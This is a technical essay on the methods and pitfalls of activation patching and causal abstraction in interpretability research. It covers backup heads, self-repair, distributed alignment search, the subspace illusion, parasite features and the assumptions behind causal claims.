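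Heads labeled "backup" behave quite differently from one another. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that noising head 2 in layer 10 lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after they had noised the Name Mover Heads, as one would expect of a backup. But three of the four heads that most resemble Name Mover Heads had about the same effect whether or not the Name Mover Heads were noised, so they seem to work alongside the Name Mover Heads all the time. The two papers' results don't clearly contradict each other, because they used different ablations and Wang and colleagues measured only direct effects.

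Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards redundancy. But dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. On factual prompts, they compared how much each layer's output directly raises the logit of the model's top answer with how far that logit falls when one ablates the layer. Ablation should lower the logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since it can also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers it lowered the logit by less.

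In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention block in layer 18, and the one in layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer. Later MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. The researchers named this compensation after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablation would show only about 30% of the original component's contribution.

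Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether this also happens with single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B separately on a million tokens of its training data, and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

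They attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to the rescaling of the residual stream before the logits, which involves no other head or MLP block. Suppose nothing but the final rescaling comes after the head. If the model divides by $S$ in the normal run and by $S'$ after the ablation, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 that the ablation removes, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale makes up for 38% of the loss. The ratio tends to exceed 1 because a head that agrees with the rest of the model makes the residual stream longer, and removing it makes the stream shorter. In a head that Rushing and Nanda chose as a clear example, this happened on 91% of the tokens where the head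 mattered most under resample ablation, and on all of them under zero ablation.

"Self-repair" is therefore a somewhat misleading name for the part that comes from rescaling, since no other component takes over the ablated head's function. Rescaling still makes the head look less important than it was.

### Path patching and direct effects

Path patching avoids most of this compensation by letting a change reach only one destination. Wang and colleagues use it to measure how a sending head affects a receiver, such as the query vector of another head or the final residual stream:

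1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt with the sender's corrupted output in place, while holding every other head at its clean output. Record what the receiver would now get as input.
3. Run the clean prompt again, change only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. Backup heads can't compensate because the second step holds them fixed. This let Wang and colleagues identify the Name Mover Heads even though knocking them out had little effect. The sender's effect may still pass through the MLP blocks, which recompute in the second step, so it is "direct" only in a limited sense.

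Path patching measures the head's direct effect while the other heads have their clean outputs, so the measurement still depends on context. It describes the model's normal operation well but doesn't predict what the model would do without the head. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only by repeating the procedure after the knockout.

The interaction is sometimes small. Path patching had shown that the four S-Inhibition Heads act on the Name Mover Heads' queries. Wang and colleagues then patched all four heads together, using prompts that reversed the information about the repeated name's position, its identity or both. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

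| | Original identity | Reversed identity |
|---|---|---|
| Original position | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Reversed position | −0.99 | −3.16 |

The four-run formula gives an interaction of 3.55 − 1.77 − (−0.99) + (−3.16) = −0.39. This is small compared with the total change of 6.71, so the effects of the two kinds of information are nearly additive.

### Which hypotheses can single patches not separate?

Kadu and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and ask which internal states an experiment reaches in the first place. Suppose site A feeds site B, and a single number describes each site's output, $a$ and $b$. In the simplest case, B responds to A along a straight line, $b = ma + c$. When an investigator patches A, B recomputes and the pair moves along that line. When the investigator patches B, A keeps its clean value $a_0$. Patching one site at a time therefore reaches only two lines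 in the plane of possible states. Now consider the term

$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

The first factor is zero whenever the investigator patches B, and the second is zero whenever the investigator patches A. So adding any multiple of this term to a hypothesis about the readout doesn't change its predictions for these experiments.

For example, let $a_0 = 1$ and $b = 2a$. Under one hypothesis, the readout is $a + b$. Under a rival hypothesis, it is $a + b + (a - 1)(b - 2a)$. Patching A to 3 moves B to 6, and both hypotheses predict 9. Patching B to 5 leaves A at 1, and both predict 6. If A is patched to 3 and B to 5 in the same run, the first hypothesis predicts 8 and the rival predicts 6.

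Kadu and colleagues measure how much single-site patching can leave undetermined by considering all polynomial hypotheses up to degree 3. With two sites, such a polynomial has 10 free coefficients, and single-site patching can fix only 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 30.0% undetermined. With five sites, there are 56 coefficients and patching can fix only 16 independent combinations, which leaves 71.4% undetermined.

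These percentages apply to idealised straight-line connections and one chosen family of hypotheses. They aren't the probability that a published circuit is wrong. The result also depends on the type of connection. When B responds to A through a normalisation step, only terms of degree 5 or higher can go undetected in the cases analysed. When B responds through a softmax, no polynomial term can.

In trained models, single-site patching gives some evidence of hidden terms, but that evidence is weak. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on pairs of attention blocks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. No hypothesis in their degree-3 family was completely hidden from single-site patching in any run. But in 171 runs, the mean square of the hidden term was over ten times larger on states from joint patching than on states from single-site patching. Joint patches would therefore make such a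 term much easier to detect, though this doesn't tell us whether the models' readouts contain one. The count isn't an estimate for models in general, because the runs share prompts and tasks and were analysed after the researchers had seen the data.

Such comparisons also depend on how far each patch moves the state. When the single-site patches covered a wider range than the joint ones, joint patching seemed weaker for some hypotheses in 105 of the 185 runs. Matching the ranges reduced this to 9 runs.

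### Does a Name Mover Head's effect carry over?

To find out whether a real circuit has such an interaction, Kadu and colleagues tested connections from S-Inhibition Heads to Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the logit difference when the S-Inhibition Head has output $u$ and the Name Mover Head has output $v$, with 0 standing for a head's clean output. Their four-point test calculates

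$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

If $T$ is zero, replacing the Name Mover Head's output has the same effect whether or not the S-Inhibition Head has changed. Ordinary patching gives $Y(0, v)$ and the clean run, but not $Y(u, v)$ or $Y(u, 0)$, because patching the S-Inhibition Head alone lets the Name Mover Head recompute its output.

Patching only the Name Mover Head predicted quite accurately what its effect would be after a change to the S-Inhibition Head. Across 31 combinations of heads and prompts, each with 256 joint states, the typical size of $T$ (its root mean square) had a median of 0.007 logits. Relative to the Name Mover Head's own typical effect, the median was 2.62%. Individual states deviated more, and the largest deviation in a run had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect.

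A replication on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates met both preregistered size limits. In every template, the average deviation stayed below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover Head's effect. The 1% limit is the better test, because the 0.10-logit limit was over ten times the deviation seen before the replication.

They still call the result exploratory because the replication's comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task was unresolved. Most deviations for those heads were too small to distinguish reliably from numerical noise.

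The more important caveat is that the four-point test sets the Name Mover Head's output by hand. In the published account, S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend, and therefore what they write, and the test excludes this effect. It shows that the two heads' outputs have nearly additive effects on the logits when both outputs are set, but it does not measure how much one head changes the other's output.

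This also explains why the small deviation is compatible with the interaction of −2.281 for a Name Mover Head in the earlier table. That interaction comes from comparing a model run entirely on the clean prompt with one run entirely on the corrupted prompt, whereas the four-point test changes one upstream head and leaves the rest of the model on the clean prompt. A head's effect can stay about the same when the rest of the model changes slightly, yet differ when it changes a lot.

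A more elaborate analysis of single-site data did not replace the two missing runs when Kadu and colleagues tried one. They fitted a degree-3 polynomial to the single-site results and used it to predict $T$, with a typical error of 7.45 logits. Assuming additivity, and so predicting zero, gave an error of 0.010, but only the joint runs could confirm that this assumption was better.

### Controlling several sites in one run

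Calculating one component's interaction with the rest of the model requires patching only one site, in both directions. The other tests require control of two or more sites in the same run. Cross-interaction tests replace the outputs of both components. The four-point test changes an upstream head while setting or holding a downstream one, and path patching holds nearly all the other heads fixed. A service that accepted only one replacement per request could not support any of these three tests, even if it offered every layer and token position. NNsight avoids this limit because one request can contain several instructions.

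Computing time is the other constraint. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 13.1 million, and at a tenth of a second per run, patching each pair once on one pair of prompts would take about 15 days, without separating token positions or testing groups of three. Researchers studying large models therefore have to rely on a hypothesis about what components do to choose which ones to patch together, and they can easily miss a backup component they didn't expect.

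## Does changing the output show that the model uses a particular variable?

If patching a site reliably changes a model's answer, the site matters, but we don't know what it represents. To claim that it holds a particular variable, such as the sum of two numbers or the order of two names, researchers have to show that the rest of the network responds to the site's state as an algorithm would respond to that variable. They usually test such claims with causal abstraction, a formal way of comparing a network with a simpler algorithm.

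### Matching a network to an algorithm

The comparison needs an algorithm with named intermediate variables, and a mapping from the network's internal states to those variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement as

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm. The map $\omega$ turns an intervention on the network into the matching intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ turns the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. So intervening on the network and translating the resulting state must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it. In practice, researchers use interchange interventions and compare only the outputs.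 Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

In the earlier example of adding three numbers, the algorithm computes $s = a + b$ and then outputs $s + c$. Suppose a network has a site with two neurons whose state is $(a, b)$, and later layers add these two numbers to $c$. On the input (2, 3, 4), the state is (2, 3) and the output is 9. On the input (6, 1, 5), the state is (6, 1), so $s$ is 7. If the site holds $s$, copying its state from the second run into the first should give 7 + 4 = 11.

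| What the investigator moves from the second run | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (6, 3) | 13 |
| Second neuron | (2, 1) | 7 |
| Whole state | (6, 1) | 11 |
| Component along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 4) | 11 |

Moving the whole state passes this test for every pair of inputs, even though the site stores $a$ and $b$ separately, before the network adds them. A perfect score for a whole site therefore shows that the later layers get $a + b$ from there, but it doesn't show that the site contains only the sum. The intervention in the last row is more specific because it changes the sum and leaves the difference between the two neurons at 1.

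In causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, the investigator keeps only what matters under the hypothesis, resamples everything else from other inputs, and checks that the behaviour stays the same. If the site matters only through $s$, the investigator can replace its state on (2, 3, 4) with its state on any input whose first two numbers add up to 5, such as (1, 4, 9), and the output should stay at 9. If the site supplied only $a$, and $b$ reached the output by another route, the output would fall to 8.

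Causal scrubbing is good at exposing a hypothesis that leaves something out but poor at detecting one that includes too much, because the investigator doesn't resample anything the hypothesis labels as relevant. A hypothesis that labels everything as relevant passes automatically.

### Learning which direction to swap

In the two-neuron example, the right direction is clear from how the network works, but it is harder to find in trained networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. No group of neurons in the network behaved like either of these intermediate results, but after a rotation of the state vector, some of the new coordinates did.

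Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training. If $h$ is the state in the current run, $h'$ the state in the other run and $R$ a rotation matrix, the patched state is

$$\tilde{h} = R^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}(Rh')_{1 \ldots k}\\(Rh)_{k+1 \ldots d}\end{pmatrix}$$

DAS rotates both states, takes the first $k$ coordinates from the other run and the rest from the current one, and rotates back. The investigator samples many pairs of inputs, works out what the algorithm would output after each swap, and adjusts the rotation $R$, but not the network's weights, by gradient descent so that the patched network gives those outputs. DAS needs only the algorithm and a site to search, rather than the complete hypothesis that scrubbing requires.

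Training can find a direction that fits only the examples it was trained on. In the two-neuron site, swapping along $(2, -1)/\sqrt{5}$ also turns 9 into 11 for the pair of inputs above. But if the second input is (3, 5, 1), the output should be 12, and swapping along that direction leaves it at 9. Swapping along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the correct output for both pairs. Researchers therefore need to train DAS on many pairs and test it on new ones.

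### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that even a direction that works on new prompts may not be one the model uses. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden neurons take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the third neuron does the copying. The first neuron is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always 0.

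Now consider only the plane of the first two neurons, and patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The two states in that plane are (5, 0) and (1, 0). Swapping along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$(1, 0) + \big[(4, 0) \cdot v\big]\,v = (1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2)$$

The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, although the third neuron still holds 1. Patching either of the first two neurons alone doesn't change the output, because the output doesn't depend on the first and the second is 0 in both runs. Patching along the diagonal works because the disconnected neuron differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers that difference to the dormant neuron. This gives the dormant neuron a value it never has in an ordinary run, so the resulting state is off-distribution.

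Makelov and colleagues returned to the IOI task in GPT-2 small to look for the same effect in a real model. The variable was the order of the two names, which the S-Inhibition Heads pass to the Name Mover Heads through the residual stream. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these heads but contributes little to the task. The researchers used DAS to search for the variable both in this block's 3,072 neurons and in the residual stream after the layer.

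A matrix turns the 3,072 neuron values into the 768 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream. Changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on the matrix's output. A direction can be split into a part that affects this output and a part that doesn't. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference, where 100% means that the two names have equal logits, and how often the model switched to the other name.

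| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction DAS found there | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that the output matrix ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction DAS found there | 140.7% | 74.8% |
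| Only the part that the Name Mover Heads' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part that those queries ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Removing the part that the output matrix maps to zero eliminates most of the effect of the direction in the MLP block. Patching the whole block makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect after removal of the part that the Name Mover Heads don't read. It also lies close to the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is good evidence that DAS found a real representation in the residual stream, although the removal test is less strict there because other heads may read the removed part.

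In the most telling control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP block's weights with random matrices. They found a direction with an even stronger effect, although random weights can't have learned anything about names. They expect such directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The block's neurons will usually vary with whatever the residual stream carries, and its output matrix can write in almost any direction. Both conditions hold whether or not the model uses the block.

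Hase and colleagues reported that ROME can edit a fact at layers where causal tracing finds little effect, and the same construction may explain why. Makelov and colleagues closely reproduced ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by intervening along a single direction in the MLP block's neurons. When they removed the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores, the edits stopped working, with scores below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is complete success. An edit can therefore work through a dormant pathway whether or not the layer stores the fact.

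### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

DAS's developers, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a direction can be genuine even if a large part of it has no effect on the next layer. Ordinary inputs make a network's states vary in some set of directions, and the next layer need not use all of them. An interchange intervention copies this natural variation, including the part that does not affect the next layer.

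They illustrate this with the third neuron of the copying network, which everybody considers genuine. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the part of the neuron's direction that the output reads is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the neuron raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching along only the part that the output reads raises it to 1.8, a fifth of the full increase, so the genuine direction seems to fail the test.

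This calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Rescaling it to length one, as a swap along a direction normally requires, brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse, but here it removes the problem. The test still can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling, because the illusory diagonal also gives 5 with rescaling and loses 60% of its effect without it.

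Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, since a rotation of the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP block's neurons with the residual stream. They think the boundary between those components is meaningful because heads and MLP blocks seem to have different functions.

The IOI experiment switched only 4.2% of the answers but reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Wu and colleagues would call that a failure to find the variable, and they point out that a fall in the logit difference can be large in percentage terms without changing any behaviour. If the right name's probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, for example, the logit difference falls by half. But the logit difference in this experiment averages about 3.5, so it fell by roughly 1.6 logits, which is a lot for one block.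 It would be strange to dismiss that effect only because other components keep the right name ahead.

Their criticism of the factual experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and evaluated it on that same pair. As in the two-neuron example, many directions will fit a single pair. Such a direction needn't represent a landmark's location in general, so its failure on further tests is unsurprising. The IOI experiment doesn't have this problem because it used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

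Both groups agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues reran the search, the direction in the residual stream after layer 8 had an interchange intervention accuracy of 70%, and the direction in the MLP block had an accuracy of 4%. They traced the variable mainly to the attention block of layer 8, where it is spread across many heads. No single head, including the two S-Inhibition Heads in that layer, scored above 0%.

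Researchers still disagree about how to describe a block when patching one direction in it changes the answer but patching the whole block does not. One description is that the block isn't involved, and the other is that it contains two representations of the variable whose effects cancel out. Both predict the same patching results, so patching alone can't decide between them. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely to be common, and their results with random weights support this view. If an untrained block contains such a direction, finding one in a trained block is very little evidence of what the model has learned.

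### How flexible may the mapping be?

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping may be any reversible function, then under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different states in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some state that produces it.

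The proof relies on the fact that a state identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can therefore compute the value any variable would have on that input. After a swap, it can produce a state that makes the network give whatever output the algorithm requires. Because the mapping's own computation produces the match, even a perfect match provides no evidence about how the network works.

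Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained non-linear mappings for the IOI task, using the order of the names as the variable. The mappings reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Pythia-410M begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping scored almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

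Training doesn't always find the perfect mapping that the theorem guarantees, though. In the task of comparing two pairs of objects, one candidate algorithm stores the identity of the first object, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every mapping. In another experiment on the IOI task, the mapping failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a mapping generalises, so testing it on new inputs may help distinguish a good explanation from a lookup table.

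Geiger, Harding and Icard develop this reply. They accept the theorem and are willing to say that, with unrestricted mappings, every network implements every algorithm for its task, because such a mapping does give an investigator control over the network. But they also want an explanation to predict what the network will do on new inputs, which a contrived mapping is unlikely to do.

One of their examples is a circuit that first computes whether the left pair of objects matches, and separately computes the final answer in one step. By comparing those two values, an investigator can work out whether the right pair matches and so map the circuit onto the algorithm that judges each pair and compares the judgements. But the circuit never judges the right pair separately, so we have no reason to expect it to handle a new kind of object there as the algorithm would.

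Restricting the mapping to linear functions is a second remedy, since later layers can easily read information that lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that is stored only non-linearly, although small recurrent networks store sequences that way. But an investigator who allows only linear mappings will miss any variable that the model stores non-linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to choose between missing such variables and accepting meaningless matches. They find it suggestive that the accuracy of linear mappings rises with the model's own performance during training, but they can't formally justify this intuition.

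### Benchmark results and parasite features

The MIB benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models, includes a competition for locating variables. Each entry specifies a site and a way of dividing its state into features. The evaluators swap the feature said to hold the variable and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained without information about any task, were no better than ordinary neurons.

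*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components improved substantially on these results later in 2025. The theorem on non-linear mappings makes these gains hard to interpret, because a higher score may mean that the method has located the variable more precisely, or just that a more flexible mapping can make more outputs correct.

One variable in the benchmark, the carry in addition, shows that even linear mappings can do this. To add 27 and 64, an algorithm like the one taught at school carries a one, because 7 + 4 is more than 9. If the investigator swaps in the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but rotations could not locate the carry. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried mappings that rotate the state and then apply an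 arbitrary linear function to two of its coordinates. With this small addition, the swap worked much better, most of all in layer 20.

They argue that the model doesn't use what they found. Their mapping combines two unrelated directions. One separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other shifts the answer by ten. They call such a combination a parasite feature.

An invented example shows why stretching helps. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without. A second coordinate is 0 for all sums, but would change the tens digit if it rose above 3 or fell below −3. A swap along a rotated direction can move the second coordinate by at most 1, half the distance between the two groups, just as a difference of (4, 0) became a shift of (2, 2) in the copying network. A mapping that can also stretch the space has no such limit and can move the second coordinate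 by 10. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions.

Three observations support their interpretation of the carry:

- Ordinary sums all lie in a neutral region of the two-dimensional space that the mapping found. They differ along one diagonal, while the answer changes along the other. In a comparison case that the researchers consider genuine, whether a subject is singular or plural, each prompt lies in the region that produces its own verb form.
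- Removing both dimensions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points.
- The same method could use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no carry in a two-digit sum would do.

The ablation is weaker evidence than it looks. The 0.3-point drop is more than twice the spread of the random removals, and the researchers acknowledge that other components may have compensated for the loss. I find the last observation hardest to explain if the model used this feature as a carry.

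Their other test case is clearer. They invented a grammar rule that gives feminine subjects plural verbs, so that "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". Neither English nor Pythia-1B follows this rule. Nevertheless, they found a mapping in which swapping the subject's gender changed the number of the verb, even on sentences they had kept out of training. Testing on new sentences of the same kind is therefore not enough to detect a parasite feature.

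In the dispute about the subspace illusion, Wu and colleagues objected to treating a direction as suspect merely because the next layer ignores part of it. That objection doesn't apply to a parasite feature, because the model may well use both directions, for separate purposes. The argument now rests on the claim that the two directions are unrelated. This is hard to deny for gender and verb number, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues admit that they have no general definition of independence inside a network. For a plausible variable such as the carry, the investigator still has to argue the case from several pieces of evidence.

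### Several explanations for one network

Even without illusions, more than one explanation can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its six hidden neurons form only 63 groups, so an exhaustive search is easy.

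XOR can be computed in several ways. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another checks, for each input, whether it is 1 while the other is 0. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on a network, and both matched it with 100% accuracy, each at more than one place, even though it seems that a network should implement at most one of them because their intermediate variables differ. Starting instead from circuits within the network, they found many that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and more than one consistent way to interpret the neurons of a given circuit as logic gates.

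Finding the same algorithm at two places in a network isn't always a contradiction, because the network can pass a variable from one layer to the next. It is more troubling to find two different algorithms, since an investigator who had tried only one would have reported a perfect result and stopped. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions without this settling where the network represents each variable.

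Méloux and colleagues suggest that one could either accept several explanations, as long as each predicts or controls the network's behaviour, or require an explanation to meet further criteria. The first option is reasonable for someone who only wants to steer a model. It won't satisfy an evaluator who wants to know whether a model computes a particular thing, because the rival explanations differ on this. The paper's evidence comes from tiny networks and logical functions. Nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a language model, so we don't know how many rivals a typical published explanation has.

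### The access these tests require

An interchange intervention requires reading the full state vector at a site in one run and writing all or part of it into another. DAS usually also needs gradients, because it learns from how the output responds to small changes in the patched state. Without gradients, an investigator could estimate each slope by making a small change and rerunning the model, but this would take more than 7,000 extra runs per training step for a single direction in Kimi K2's residual stream, which is 7,168 numbers wide. Searching for individual neurons by trial takes less computation, but it misses variables that lie along other directions. Once a direction has been found, others can test it without gradients.

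Some of the checks require more access. Makelov and colleagues needed the weights of the matrix after the site to split a direction into the part that affects the next layer and the part that doesn't. Anyone with open weights has all of this access, and an AL3 evaluator would too. The developer of a closed model could also run DAS itself and return only the accuracy, but then outsiders couldn't check for a dormant pathway or a parasite feature.

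An AL2 evaluator with only a probe could still find a direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, or feminine subjects from masculine ones. Pythia-1B has a direction that separates subjects by gender, but that direction is unrelated to whether the next verb is singular or plural.

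## How far does a patching result generalise, and which assumptions does it need?

Swapping a subject's gender in Pythia-1B changes the verb, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model normally uses gender to choose the verb form. How far a measured effect generalises depends on the kind of claim being made, the assumptions behind it, and how the investigator chose the prompts.

### Three levels of causal claim

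Judea Pearl, whose work on mediation lies behind the effects that patching measures, sorts causal questions into three levels.

| Level | Question | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do two things go together? | A probe on the layer 10 state predicts whether the model will refuse a request. |
| Intervention | What happens, on average, if one changes something? | Patching in layer 10 states from harmful requests makes the model refuse harmless ones more often. |
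| Counterfactual | What would have happened in this particular case? | The model answered this harmful request, but it would have refused if its layer 10 state had come from that other request. |

Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interpretability researchers often overlook this. A patching experiment shows that changing a site changes the output on average over some set of prompts. Papers then call the site "the mechanism" for the behaviour, which suggests that the model needs the site and that nothing else does the same job.

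They compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, and in 53.5% of cases the wording belonged to a higher level than the method. The share fell to 47.0% when they did not count claims whose only fault was a definite article or a conventional verb.

These figures reflect how claims are worded more than the evidence behind them. The coding rules place "encodes" and "represents" at the counterfactual level, though many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the information. A hedge such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's level. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, annotated the claims, and when seven models classified them again, they agreed only moderately about the wording. Joshi and colleagues themselves say the figures don't show that the underlying findings are unreliable.

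### Can one rerun a network to answer a counterfactual?

Counterfactuals are hard in medicine because we can't observe whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Pearl's procedure is to infer the unobserved background factors from what happened, change the variable of interest, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step, because it lacks the structural model that the other two require.

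That seems too strict for questions about a network's own states. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes a network as a causal model in which the input comes from outside and fixed functions determine everything else. The investigator already knows the prompt and has the functions, so there are no hidden background factors to infer. One patched run can therefore show whether the model would have answered "Rome" to the Eiffel Tower prompt if its layer 5 state had been the one from the Colosseum prompt. If the model samples its words, the investigator also has to reuse the original run's random numbers.

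The same applies to necessity. Joshi and colleagues classify as counterfactual the claim that a particular prompt's output would have changed without some component. A single ablation run settles this claim for a stated replacement value. They list when patching and counterfactuals coincide as an open question, but it is hard to see how the two could differ for a fully specified change to a state.

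Rerunning the network doesn't reveal what a state means, however. The phrase "if the model had not known where the Eiffel Tower is" doesn't specify which state to insert. The investigator could insert zeros, an average, or the state from a prompt about the Colosseum, and each might give a different answer. More runs of the same kind won't solve this problem, because the difficulty lies in defining the variable. For example, if the cheerful prompts are all about holidays and the gloomy ones are all about work, patching between them can't separate tone from topic.

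Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task carries over only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it but fail in use. They are responding to researchers who would avoid the problem of generalisation by judging methods only on whether they succeed at useful test tasks. Their examples are model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt and probes that fail on new kinds of text. Such failures show that a good score on one set of prompts is weak evidence about another, though they don't make the original measurements wrong.

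### What patching has to assume

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the data to single out one causal conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for activation patching:

- The circuit is complete, so the components under study account for every causal route to the behaviour. The backup heads in GPT-2 small would refute this for an account that included only the Name Mover Heads.
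- The patch activates no dormant route. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP block probably worked through such a route.
- The readout is adequate, meaning that it measures the behaviour the claim is about. A logit difference can fail here, since a patch that makes every token equally likely may score 50% recovery.

How many of these assumptions are needed depends on the claim. Reporting that restoring a head raised the logit difference by 1.2 on certain prompts requires none of them. Claiming that the head contributes to the right answer in ordinary runs requires the second and third. Completeness is needed only for the claim that the whole mechanism has been found.

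Lin and Liu want papers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, on what basis. The main text would list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, researchers would provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a description of the result that would count against it. They would also discuss how their conclusions would change if the assumption failed. The proposal follows econometrics, where someone estimating the effect of a training programme is expected to state assumptions, such as that one person's participation doesn't affect another person's outcome.

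### Two audits and their limits

Lin and Liu support the proposal with two audits. In the first, one coder examined ten deliberately chosen papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Five supported a causal claim with a performance measure, such as faithfulness, without separately stating the claim's assumptions, and three more did so in part.

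In the second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section in any of them. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a performance measure in place of assumptions, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements.

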